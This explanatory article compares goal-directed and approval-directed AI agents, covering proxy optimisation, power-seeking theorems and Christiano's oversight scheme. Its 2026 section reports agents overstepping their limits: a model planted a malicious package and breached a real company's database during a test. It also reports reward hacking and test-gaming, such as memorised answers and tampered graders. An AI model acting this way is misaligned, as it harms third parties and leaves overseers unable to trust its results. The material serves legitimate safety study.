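# Goal-directed and approval-directed AI agents: robustness and usefulness compared

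## Two ways for an AI agent to choose what to do

An AI agent is a computer system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, usually many times during one task. A goal-directed agent chooses the action it expects to do most to bring about some outcome, while an approval-directed agent chooses the action it expects a human overseer to rate highest after thinking it over. Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend), proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to goal-directed ones in a 2014 blog post, now on the website Arbital as *Approval directed agents*.

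Suppose the owner of an online shop tells an AI assistant to reduce customer complaints and gives it access to the website and the mail system. The assistant has three options: it could send vouchers to recent customers, fix the address form, which may be causing parcels to go astray, or move the link to the complaints page somewhere few customers will look.

A goal-directed assistant whose goal is to reduce complaints estimates how many complaints each option would lead to and picks the option with the fewest. Hiding the link does very well on that measure. An approval-directed assistant estimates how the owner would rate each option, say from 0 to 1, if she understood the situation and had time to think. She would presumably object to hiding the link, so the assistant leaves it where it is, no matter how many complaints arrive.

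A better-worded goal would rule out this trick. Much of the dispute over the two designs is about whether anyone can word goals well enough in general.

### Reward, return and action value

The vocabulary for goal-directed agents comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by acting and receiving scores. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, reduces the subject to three signals that pass between an agent and its environment. The *state* is the information on which the agent bases its choice. For the shop, this is the complaints so far and the current website. The *action* is what the agent chooses to do, and the *reward* is a single number it receives after each action. A *policy* is a rule that maps each state to an action, or to probabilities of actions.

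The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of the rewards over an episode, where an episode is one run of the task from start to finish. Designers usually *discount* later rewards, multiplying each by a further factor γ (the discount rate, between 0 and 1) for every step of delay:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

The *action value*, written Q, is the return to expect from taking an action now and acting well afterwards.

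Suppose the shop's assistant earns one point for every complaint below the usual weekly number, the episode lasts three weeks, γ is ½, and the assistant can make only one change. Vouchers calm people down for a week, so they earn 4, 0 and 0, a return of 4. Correcting the address form earns nothing in the first week. If the form was causing the complaints, the correction then earns 8 in each of the other two weeks, so the return is 0 + ½ × 8 + ¼ × 8 = 6. If it wasn't, the return is 0. With a ¾ probability that the form was the cause, the action value is ¾ × 6 = 4.5. Hiding the link earns 3, 8 and 8, a return of 3 + 4 + 2 = 9.

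| Action | Expected reward in weeks 1, 2, 3 | Action value | Rating expected from the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send vouchers | 4, 0, 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| Correct the address form | 0, 6, 6 | 4.5 | 0.9 |
| Hide the complaints link | 3, 8, 8 | 9 | 0.1 |

The goal-directed assistant hides the link because that action has the largest action value, 9, while the approval-directed assistant corrects the form because that action has the highest rating, 0.9.

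If γ is 0, only the first week counts, and the agent sends vouchers. Sutton and Barto call such an agent "myopic". Ignoring later weeks is therefore not enough to make an agent sensible. The approval-directed assistant can ignore them only because the owner took weeks two and three into account when she rated the address form 0.9. In this debate, *approval* means the overseer's rating of an action, based partly on its foreseen consequences but given without observing what the action led to. The *overseer* is the person or group whose judgement guides the agent, and may have help from other AI systems.

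Sutton and Barto, by contrast, advise designers to use rewards to tell the agent what to achieve, never how to achieve it. They warn that a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may find a way to capture them while losing the game. An overseer who rates individual moves is doing more or less what they advise against. Advocates of approval have to hope that a person rating a capture will consider its effect on the rest of the game, which a fixed bonus for captures doesn't take into account.

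### What counts as goal-directed

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, call an agent goal-directed if it prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. They add that this preference drives its actions. A chess program that prefers winning to losing is goal-directed. In their view, a language model that has only learned the patterns of human text is not, but further training on instructions and human feedback typically makes it so. If so, human ratings can't be relied on to keep goals out of a system. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, says more plainly that a goal-directed system consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely.

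Both definitions require the preference to affect what the agent chooses. One can describe almost any behaviour, after the fact, as maximising something, so a definition without this requirement would include nearly every system and be useless for comparing designs.

Researchers disagree about whether goal-directedness is an objective property. In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) consider the proposal that a mouse in a maze has cheese as its goal to the extent that this hypothesis predicts its moves. If there is no cheese in the maze, random wandering fits the hypothesis as well as any other behavior. Even when there is cheese, it is unclear whether the mouse is after that piece, any cheese, or an end to hunger. They conclude that a score for goal-directedness measures only how well a formal model fits the system. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness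 of Large Language Models* (2025) makes the narrower criticism that the safety literature often fails to distinguish an agent's propensity to achieve a goal from its ability to do so.

These doubts matter a good deal for large trained networks, whose decision rule nobody wrote, but less for agents whose rule was written by an engineer, since anyone can read that rule and see whether it ranks outcomes or predicted ratings.

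### Where the idea came from

Machines were learning from human ratings of their actions before Christiano's post. In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) had a person watch a program play Tetris and score its moves. The program learned to predict the person's scores and chose the move with the highest predicted score. By its third game it was clearing more than 50 lines on average, and it reached that level about ten times faster than the best programs that learned without a teacher. Knox and Stone set the discount rate to zero, reasoning that a trainer who scores a move already has its long-term effect in mind. They wanted people to be able to teach programs quickly and with little effort. *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, also by Knox and Stone, explains that trial and error is expensive in domains such as driving, and that people who know a task should be able to pass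 on what they know without being programmers.

Christiano arrived at a similar rule from a worry about safety. In 2014 he observed that most people thinking about dangerous AI assumed machines would be goal-directed and looked for ways to make their goals agreeable. He wanted to know whether useful machines needed such goals at all, and his announcement, *Recent AI safety work*, listed the post under "ideas for building useful agents without goals". About a year later, in *Abstract approval-direction*, he added what may be his best argument. A person needs to know what an AI system knows, "and nothing more", to judge its action well enough to guide it, whereas judging whether a whole future is good might require settling every open question about what humanity should value. Judging actions is still demanding when the system knows a great deal, but people can attempt it today, and their answers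 can serve as training data.

*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits Christiano with the proposal and describes a follow-up by him (2015) and Ajeya Cotra (2018), in which approval-directed agents form a hierarchy and help the human at the top judge more accurately. Christiano's 2014 post argued that searching blindly through possible agents and keeping those that test well probably could not produce an approval-directed one. By about 2016 he had changed his mind and thought that such a search probably could, including gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment engineers use to train neural networks. His posts that year discussed the overseer's job, including how to reward an action whose important effects lie far in the future.

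Some time passed before anyone tested the idea directly in experiments. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind defined a training method mathematically and tried it on language models. They cite Christiano's agents as having a similar conceptual target.

### Decision rule, training signal, permission

Approval can enter at three points in an agent's life, and the shop assistant would be a different machine in each case.

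The owner's approval can be the assistant's *decision rule*. The assistant predicts how the owner would rate each option and picks the one with the highest predicted rating. In Christiano's 2014 post, the owner could have a hundred such assistants and spend the day on the beach, because the ratings are hypothetical and she need not actually give any.

Approval can also be the *training signal*. The owner, or more likely a hired team or another AI model, scores actions while the assistant is still learning, and training makes the high-scoring actions more likely. Afterwards the assistant acts on whatever it has learned, which may or may not include anything like a prediction of the owner's rating. Christiano acknowledged that agents that win approval in tests may not necessarily seek it elsewhere, just as evolution selected humans for reproduction without making them reliable at maximising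 it. In MONA, which uses approval as a training signal, the overseer scores each step for its expected future usefulness, and training reinforces the step based only on its own immediate feedback. Knox and Stone's Tetris player combined the two arrangements, since human scores trained a model and the model then chose the moves.

Finally, approval can mean *permission* that the assistant must get before it acts. People who work with AI agents in 2026 usually use the word this way. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes the usual gate, in which the software blocks some actions, allows harmless ones, and refers the rest to a human. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has five settings, from asking before every dangerous action to never asking. Agents now carry out chains of actions too long for anyone to approve each one, so *The 2026 Singapore Consensus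 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends human decisions at points chosen by how risky and reversible the actions are.

Unlike the other two, permission only filters. A gate can stop the assistant from hiding the complaints link, but it cannot make the assistant think of the address form. The agent behind the gate may well be goal-directed, ranking its options by expected complaints and submitting the next one after a refusal. Evidence about permission also applies only partly to the other two approaches. Users who face too many requests click "approve" by reflex, which is a serious problem for gates and probably for the people who score training examples. But those clicks are fairly weak evidence of what the same users would conclude after a few hours' thought, which is what the agent must predict under Christiano's rule.

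### Approving, imitating and judging results

In a further post on Arbital, Christiano classed both approval-directed agents and imitators as "act-based" but distinguished between them. An approval-directed agent takes the action its user would most approve of, while an imitator takes the action its user would tell it to take. If the shop's owner cannot program, she would never tell an assistant how to rewrite the address form, but she may still recognise a good repair when the assistant explains one.

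*Deep TAMER* (2017) shows how much the two can differ. Nine people each spent 15 minutes training an agent to play the video game Bowling by scoring its play, and six of the agents bowled better than their trainers. An agent that only copied its trainer would have had trouble doing that. Bowling is a favorable case, though, because the trainers watched the game as they scored it, so their feedback may have reflected how a throw turned out as well as how it looked.

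A reader in the discussion of *Recent AI safety work* asked how an approval-directed agent differs from an upload, a running copy of the overseer's mind. The reply was that the agent doesn't simulate a person, just as a goal-directed agent doesn't simulate the universe. Each predicts what it needs to, with varying accuracy. The overseer can also use the agent's help to form a judgement, so the agent may have to meet a higher standard than the overseer could alone.

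If the owner waits a month, sees that complaints have halved and gives the assistant full marks, she is rating an outcome rather than the action itself. An assistant that learns from such marks has an incentive to hide the link, as long as she doesn't find out. In Farquhar and colleagues' method, overseers may consult prediction markets or commission entire research projects before rating a step, but they may not look at what the agent's action led to. In a test on loan applications, the researchers relaxed this rule by letting a frozen model finish the task and computing approval from the score of its decision. The cheating that their method had prevented came back.

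Other researchers see more value in hindsight. Farquhar and colleagues discuss a proposal by Liang and colleagues to show raters the simulated outcome of an AI system's action, as a remedy for models that flatter their users. Christiano's original post allowed the imagined overseer "the benefit of hindsight". Software teams already use both kinds of judgement when they review finished code and approve actions. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a study of developers who work with coding agents, recommends treating the two as separate checks.

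### The trade between robustness and usefulness

The owner's judgement saved the shop from the hidden link, but it can also keep the shop from a good remedy. Suppose most of the complaints come from parcels broken in the Friday rush at the depot, and the best remedy is to send nothing on Fridays. The owner is sure that slower delivery will annoy people. A goal-directed assistant with a good forecast stops sending parcels on Fridays, and complaints fall. An approval-directed assistant does so only if it expects her to change her mind after thinking it over, and she might not.

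Christiano expected approval-directed agents to have the benefits of goal-directed ones in most situations while being easier to define and more robust to errors. In his post on act-based agents, he also acknowledged that they have only as much foresight as their users, and that in some sense this is why they are robust. If that is right, robustness and usefulness cannot be assessed separately. The question is how much robustness an agent gains by choosing its actions based on human judgement, and how much useful work it can no longer do.

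## Why goals make agents useful, and what a slightly wrong goal does

A designer who gives an agent a goal must be able to recognise a good result but needn't know how to achieve it. The shop's owner can count complaints without knowing that the address form causes them. Someone who couldn't write a database can still run queries on one and check the answers. The agent searches for a method, and sometimes it finds one that no person would have suggested, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did in 2016 with Move 37.

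Training also assigns credit to early actions automatically. If the shop's assistant practises in a simulator, the runs in which it corrects the form tend to end with a higher return, so training makes the correction more likely despite its slow start. Nobody has to recognise in week one that the correction was a good idea, as the overseer would if the training signal were approval.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) point out in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that AI researchers often assume better optimisation produces more value for the user. That is true if the goal captures everything the user wants. In practice, designers rely on a *proxy*, a measure that stands in for what they want, such as the number of complaints for customer satisfaction. A proxy that is nearly right can still lead a capable agent badly astray.

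### The best of 1,000 plans

Suppose an agent draws up 1,000 plans and carries out the one with the highest proxy score. The true value V of each plan follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score U adds an independent error X with the same distribution:

U = V + X

The errors average zero, so the proxy is right on average. The variances of value and error add, so U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 1,000 standard normal draws averages about 3.24, so the winning plan scores about 1.41 × 3.24 ≈ 4.6. Value and error contribute equally to the spread of scores, so on average each makes up half of the winner's score, and the winner is worth about 2.3.

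A plan ranks first partly because it is good and partly because it is overrated, so the proxy overstates the winner's value by a factor of two even though it is unbiased across all plans. The winner is still worth 2.3, far better than the average of 0 for a plan picked at random, while a perfect measure would have found a plan worth 3.24. Searching more also helps. With a million plans, the winner scores about 6.9 and is worth about 3.4. The agent misses about 29% of the available gain because of this kind of error, however long it searches, but the error does no other harm.

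The result changes if a few errors are enormous. Suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x², for any x above 1. The largest of 1,000 errors is typically about 38, while true values still rarely exceed about 3. The highest-scoring plan is almost always the one with the largest error, and its expected true value is close to zero. Hiding the complaints link is such a plan, because it lowers the number of complaints however unhappy the customers are.

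*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. An error is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. If the error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, then as the score threshold rises, the expected true value of the plans above it falls back to the average. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, that expected value instead grows without bound.

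The usual safeguard does not work in the heavy-tailed case. Developers who train a language model on human feedback normally penalise it for straying from the original model, as measured by the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities that two models give to the same outputs. Kwa and colleagues show that a model can reach any average reward with almost no penalty by behaving normally almost all the time and very rarely producing an output with an enormous score. Such a model may be no more useful than the original.

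Kwa and colleagues tested whether real reward models, the networks that predict human ratings, have such errors. They had one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, score 16,000 texts written by another model, and the scores looked roughly normally distributed. A deliberate search for high-scoring text also found little that training could exploit. These results are reassuring, but they cover only two fairly small reward models. The favourable theorem also requires the error to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues say this assumption seems to fail in practice.

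### A small average error can still mislead

Developers usually check a reward model on the responses a language model typically gives, but an optimiser selects untypical ones. Suppose a reward model is exactly right about 999 responses in 1,000 and gives the remaining one, which is worthless, the highest score of all. Its average error is tiny, and an agent that generates ten responses and returns the top-rated one will return a worthless response only about 1% of the time. With the same reward model, and so the same average error, that figure rises to 63% if the agent generates 1,000 responses and to over 99% if it generates 5,000.

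This procedure is called best-of-N. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that it can get worse once N passes a critical size. In one of their tests, on grade-school mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell as N grew, while the reward model's scores stayed high. They also prove a limit for any method that has only the language model and an imperfect reward model to work with. However clever the method, there are cases in which it falls short of a policy worth matching by at least

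¼ √(C × ε²)

Here ε² is the reward model's mean squared error on typical responses, and C measures how much more often the better policy gives its responses than the original model does. If the better policy always gives an answer that the original model produces 1% of the time, C is 100. With an ε² of 0.01, the shortfall can then reach 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the worst case. Under this formula, the reward model has to be more accurate when good answers are rarer, and finding rare good answers is the main reason to search.

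### Goals that leave something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study a different mistake, in which the goal is accurate about what it includes but omits something the person values. In their example, a company ranks posts for its users and cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of these four quantities. The paper models limited resources by requiring their squares to total at most 100.

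At the best allocation, each of the four numbers is 5 and the total is 20. An agent whose goal is revenue plus engagement pushes those two up to about 7.1 each and lets the other two fall as far as they can. If they can fall to zero, the total is 14.1. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off, and ended below its starting point for every pair of attributes they tried as the goal.

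Their main theorem gives conditions under which true utility eventually falls below any given level. The agent must keep optimising a fixed, incomplete goal indefinitely. Changing the world far enough in any direction must become either impossible or undesirable, as happens, for example, when every attribute brings diminishing returns. At least one omitted attribute must also be able to fall far enough to cause the loss of utility. This last condition matters a good deal in applications because some attributes have a minimum. The diversity of posts, for instance, can't fall below zero, so a recommender can do only finite harm to it.

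Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider two remedies. The first is for the agent to leave every omitted attribute as it was. Each gain on its goal is then a real gain, but it is hard to make an agent leave alone a long list of things that nobody has written down. The second is for the person to revise the goal often, which works if the agent changes the world slowly compared with the revisions and doesn't waste resources along the way. The two remedies together lead to the best possible state. But the agent must not interfere with the person's ability to change its goal, and there is an old argument that many agents would have a reason to interfere.

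### Why many goals favour staying switched on

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The basic AI drives* that a system with a harmless goal can still do harm. A shop assistant whose goal is to prevent complaints can't prevent any while it is switched off, and it can usually prevent more if it has more money and access. The same is true of many other goals. Self-protection and acquiring resources are therefore *instrumental goals*, which an agent pursues because they help it achieve its other goals. Keeping its current goal is often another, because the assistant would prevent fewer complaints if its goal changed.

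Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) formalised part of this in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. For example, an agent might face a fork where going left switches it off for good and going right leads through a hallway to three rooms, in any of which it can stay forever. If the agent maximises its average reward over the long run, it turns left only when being off earns more than each of the three rooms does. With the four rewards assigned at random, it would turn left one time in four.

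Turner and colleagues measure a state's power by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. They prove that in environments with the right symmetries, keeping options open tends to be both optimal and power-seeking. The proof doesn't depend on random rewards. Suppose an agent can either switch off or enter one of several rooms. If its rewards make being off the best option, swapping that reward with the reward for any one room makes that room the best, so most arrangements of the same rewards favour staying on. In Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leads to a single "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of possibilities. Most possible reward functions for the game therefore favour staying alive, even though hardly any of them resemble its real score.

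"Most" here counts every rearrangement of rewards equally, but designers don't choose rewards by shuffling them. The theorems also assume that agents act optimally in a world with finitely many states, all of which they can observe. Turner and colleagues acknowledge these limits, but add that writing down a reward that avoids the problem may still be hard. The shutdown result also assumes that the agent cares about the distant future. If only the next reward counts, the agent at the fork compares one state on the left with one on the right, and with random rewards it is equally likely to choose either.

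A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), extends the argument to many decision-making rules that don't optimise perfectly. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies it to trained systems, provided they optimise the reward they were trained on, which no theorem can establish for a particular network.

### Frontier agents in 2026

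In several tests during 2026, agents with limited and fairly ordinary tasks broke into real organisations' systems. Anthropic examined four such incidents involving its Claude models in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026). Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to retrieve a secret (the flag) from a fictional company's machine. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error meant that they did. None of the prompts listed the systems the models were allowed to attack. Much as in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the goal left out something its designers cared about.

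In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 planted a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software comes, so that the target would install it. To get the account it needed, it tried a series of email providers, looked for a phone number, and briefly searched for cryptocurrency to pay for one. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one leaked credentials that the model used to enter a real security company's database.

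Throughout, Mythos 5 wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Anthropic later showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. Researchers then replayed the moment just before the model committed to the plan and added signs that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that it might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%, but went ahead about as often as before. It gave up the original upload route only when the researchers told it outright that the host was live on the public internet.

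The search for accounts and money looks like Omohundro's resource acquisition on a small scale. Other details fit his argument less well. Anthropic found no goals beyond the exercise and no attempt to conceal anything. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which had accidentally made its task impossible, tried eight times to abandon it, which an agent intent on staying active would be unlikely to do. When the command to abort failed, the model attacked a third party's machine.

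Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. An automated auditor was actively trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the differences between models are more informative than the percentages themselves. In every harmful run, the model also correctly wrote that at least part of the situation was fake.

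Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning, but it suspects that *reward hacking* in training explains much of why some models try to escape a test environment more readily than others. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it. In another simulation, a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained to reward hack attacked a copy of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and benchmarks, in 38% of runs, while eight production models never did. The scenario imitates a real attack in July 2026. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), recounts how OpenAI's models carried out that attack, apparently to cheat on their tests.

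Coding tasks let researchers measure reward hacking more systematically. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had coding agents write 30 programs, from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see one set of tests, which checked each feature separately. A hidden set checked whether the same features worked together, as the specification required. The researchers measured reward hacking by the difference between the two pass rates.

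Nearly every agent passed nearly all the visible tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores was at most 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines, but it reached 100 for programs over 25,000 lines, where an agent passed every visible test and failed every hidden one. The upper end of the gap grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in program length, although length explained only about a fifth of the variation. One agent plainly cheated by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a table of memorised answers. Many of the other failures may be ordinary bad engineering, since an agent that tries honestly but can't make the parts fit together produces the same gap.

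*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) more directly counted shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the grading code, and found rates from 0% to 13.9% across 13 frontier models. Rates can be much higher on particular tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reported a rate of 80% in one test in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The rate was still 80% when "Please do not cheat" was added, and 95% when the models were asked to use methods the designer had probably intended. When asked, the models could say that users would not want this behaviour, so a better understanding of the user's wishes would not have been enough to stop it.

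It is unclear whether more capable models cheat more. Zhao and colleagues found smaller gaps in stronger models, while Cursor, a company that sells a coding agent, found more hacking in newer models, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Rogero concludes that the evidence on how often capable models cheat is mixed, but that their cheating has become more sophisticated.

### Better checks and milder optimisation

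An imperfect goal is not always dangerous. When its errors are normally distributed, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans is still a good plan, and the ranking system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example helped its users until it optimised too far. Hard optimisation is also fine when a check covers everything that matters. A sound proof checker accepts only valid proofs, so if an agent searches a million attempts and finds one that passes, it has a valid proof of the statement it was given.

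Most checks are easier to cheat, but designers can improve them. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, treats the agents' code as potentially hostile. Its grading software rebuilds each program from source, runs it without permission to read the expected answers or write the score, and on some tasks uses altered versions of public tests so that memorised answers fail. The researchers also attacked their own graders during development. When Cursor tried a stricter testing set-up, the pass rate of Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest setting dropped from 91% to 82%.

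The checks developers use in training and testing could be much better. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, examined 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, and found that the tests for 28.5% of them accepted an incorrect solution. Frontier models passed those tasks about 14 percentage points more often than other tasks of similar difficulty. Deliberate cheating may not explain the whole difference, because weak tests also accept honest mistakes.

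Another approach is to optimise less. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) announced Jessica Taylor's proposal for agents called quantilizers, for cases such as a stock-trading agent whose goal doesn't penalise causing a market crash. A quantilizer starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, ranks the actions by the proxy, and picks at random from the top fraction q. It therefore takes any given action at most 1/q times as often as the trusted distribution would, and its expected harm is at most 1/q times as great.

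A change to the example of the 1,000 plans shows the harm this can do. In the new version, one plan is a disaster with an enormous proxy score, and the others still have normal errors.

| How the agent chooses | Average true value of the ordinary plans it picks from | Chance of picking the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| At random from all 1,000 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| At random from the top 100 | 1.2 | 1 in 100 |
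| At random from the top 10 | 1.9 | 1 in 10 |
| Always the top plan | none left to pick | certain |

Choosing from the top 100 gives up nearly half of the 2.3 that the maximiser would have gained without the disaster. A 1% risk is also tolerable only if the agent rarely takes it. Over 100 independent choices, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%, and Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions in the PyPI run. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple in it, and asks where a trusted heap would come from. The method also doesn't remove the tendency to seek power, since the 2022 paper on retargetable decision-makers covers quantilizers too.

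Less wasteful versions exist for language models. Huang and colleagues designed an alternative to best-of-N that gives less weight to high scores for responses the original model would rarely give, and proved that extra search does not make it worse. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) reports that a softened form of best-of-N helps when the reward model is poor. For agents in general, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that optimising less strongly across the board would carry "a significant performance cost", because it weakens good planning along with bad. The paper is more favourable to limiting how far ahead training rewards an agent for planning. Approval-directed agents also pick the highest-scoring option out of many, so they will choose a rare action if its predicted rating is far too high, though their defenders expect such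 errors to do less damage.

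## How an approval-directed agent chooses an action

In Christiano's 2014 post on Arbital, an agent called Arthur works for a human called Hugh. Arthur lists the actions open to it, estimates the rating Hugh would give each one "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest expected rating.

"Expected" means averaged over the agent's uncertainty about the person. Suppose a shop's assistant is considering a refund for an angry customer. It estimates a 60% chance that the owner would rate the refund 1 and a 40% chance that she would rate it 0.2, so the expected rating is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.68. Asking her first is also an action, and the assistant is confident she would rate it 0.8, since answering takes her only a minute, so it asks. If it were 90% sure that she would rate the refund 1, the expected rating would be 0.92 and the assistant would give the refund without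 asking.

An agent that is wrongly sure of what its overseer wants won't ask her. Christiano therefore suggests that when the stakes are high, the overseer should sometimes rate "consult me" highest even if the agent already knows what she wants. The agent will then also ask when it mistakenly thinks it knows.

Apart from such consultations, the ratings are hypothetical, so the imagined Hugh can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second, with powerful computers and many assistants to help him. He can also rate much smaller steps, such as Arthur's choices of which lines to examine next in a chess game instead of its final move. Christiano argues that if Hugh thought in depth about each of billions of such steps, the whole system could be much smarter than he is, although each step must still look good to him, which limits what the agent can do.

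### How the overseer should rate

Hugh should give a higher rating to the action he expects to have better consequences, but how much higher also matters. The simplest scheme gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0. Christiano shows how this can go wrong with an example in which Arthur considers driving across a bridge. Arthur thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse and that Hugh knows for sure whether it will.

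Suppose the alternative is a detour. Hugh would rate driving across the bridge 1 if the bridge will hold, because it is then the best action, and 0 if the bridge will collapse. Driving across therefore has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur drives onto the bridge. These ratings measure how likely an action is to be the best one, but not how bad the result is if it isn't. A 1% chance of a flat tyre lowers the expected rating as much as a 1% chance of death.

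The problem arises because Hugh knows more than Arthur. If Hugh were as unsure about the bridge as Arthur is, he would consider the detour the best action and rate it 1.

Christiano suggests two fixes. Hugh can judge Arthur by what it knew beforehand, and rate crossing highly only if Arthur knew that the bridge was safe. Or he can scale his ratings to the stakes, giving a very bad rating for driving onto a bridge that collapses and only a small penalty for unnecessary caution.

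| How Hugh rates | Crossing, if the bridge holds / collapses | Detour, if the bridge holds / collapses | Expected rating for crossing | Expected rating for the detour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the best action, 0 for the rest | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| By what Arthur knew | 0 / 0 | 1 / 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Scaled to the stakes | 1 / 0 | 0.999 / 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.999 |

With scaled ratings, Arthur takes the detour only if Hugh would rate it above 0.99, meaning that Hugh considers a detour less than a hundredth as bad as a collapse. That is the right comparison, but people are not used to making it on a scale from 0 to 1. If Hugh finds detours mildly annoying and rates them 0.9, Arthur will cross the bridge. Hugh can avoid this arithmetic by judging the action by what Arthur knew, but then he has to know what Arthur believed and why. If he wrongly thinks Arthur inspected the bridge, he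 will approve of the crossing. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably both scale his ratings and judge by what Arthur knew.

### How much the overseer needs to know

In Christiano's later Arbital post, an AI system chooses between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. A person who reflected for long enough could work out which one. The overseer does not necessarily have to do all this reflecting before her ratings are useful.

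Suppose the system has a clue that makes box A 70% likely to be the right one. An overseer with the same clue would consider A the better bet and rate it 1, so the system takes A. An overseer who would go on to discover the truth might rate either box 1, but the system expects a rating of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B, so it still takes A. Her extra reflection makes no difference because the system can't predict what she would conclude. But if the overseer lacks the clue and has some weak reason to prefer B, the system takes B even though its own evidence favours A.

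The overseer therefore needs to think for at least as long as the system, with at least as much evidence, but she doesn't need to do more. As Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* puts it, the rating "just needs to be as wise as the AI itself". Ratings of 1 and 0 are good enough in the diamond example because the two possible mistakes are equally bad. In the bridge example they aren't, so the overseer's extra knowledge is harmless only if her ratings reflect how bad each mistake would be.

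Judging a whole future has no such limit, because the future could last billions of years and raise every open question about what to value. Some actions also raise those questions because their effects last a long time, but to judge them the overseer only needs to be at least as well informed as the agent. Christiano left open whether people with AI assistants could understand everything their AI systems understand.

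### Three ways to define approval

A program can't act on "what Hugh would think" until someone defines it in terms the program can use. This is easiest with a system that can assign a probability to any sentence in ordinary language. The designer has it estimate how Hugh would rate an action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The designer can replace Hugh with a committee by editing the question. Such a system was hypothetical in 2014, but anyone can now put this kind of question to a language model, though the model may not forecast a person's considered opinion well.

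At the opposite extreme, the system can handle only exact mathematical statements, so approval needs a formal definition. Arbital's *Implementing our considered judgment* defines a person's considered judgement on a question as the answer she would write after a few days' work, with the help of an oracle that instantly gives her considered judgement on any other question. For example, to find out whether White can win from a chess position, she asks the oracle about the position after each of White's possible moves, and answers yes if White can win from any of them.

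The definition is circular, but mathematics can handle that. Call the oracle J and the answers she gives with its help R(J). J is her considered judgement if

R(J) = J

so that further reflection of the same kind changes nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, provided it may answer at random. It doesn't guarantee that J is sensible. Christiano considers an answer so harmful that whoever reads it writes the same answer to whatever question they are working on. An oracle that always gave this answer would also satisfy the equation. He was optimistic that enough checking would prevent such cases, but in his 2014 post he called himself "pretty hesitant" about formal definitions of this kind.

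The person also wouldn't have to spend days on every question. In Christiano's scheme, she answers 1% of the time, and the machine otherwise predicts what she would have said. His first version trained the predictor on random questions. He noticed that nearly all random strings are gibberish, so the predictor could score 99.999% in training and still get every meaningful question wrong. He proposed instead to train it on the sort of questions the machine has to answer.

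The remaining option is to define approval by labelled examples. Hugh can enter a rating for any action at any time, and Arthur learns to predict these ratings. Christiano was less comfortable with this method and wouldn't have used it when the stakes were high. A clever enough agent learns that "approval" refers to whatever Hugh will eventually enter. If a stranger gets access to the ratings, the agent might start following the stranger's wishes as soon as it expects false entries, even before they are made.

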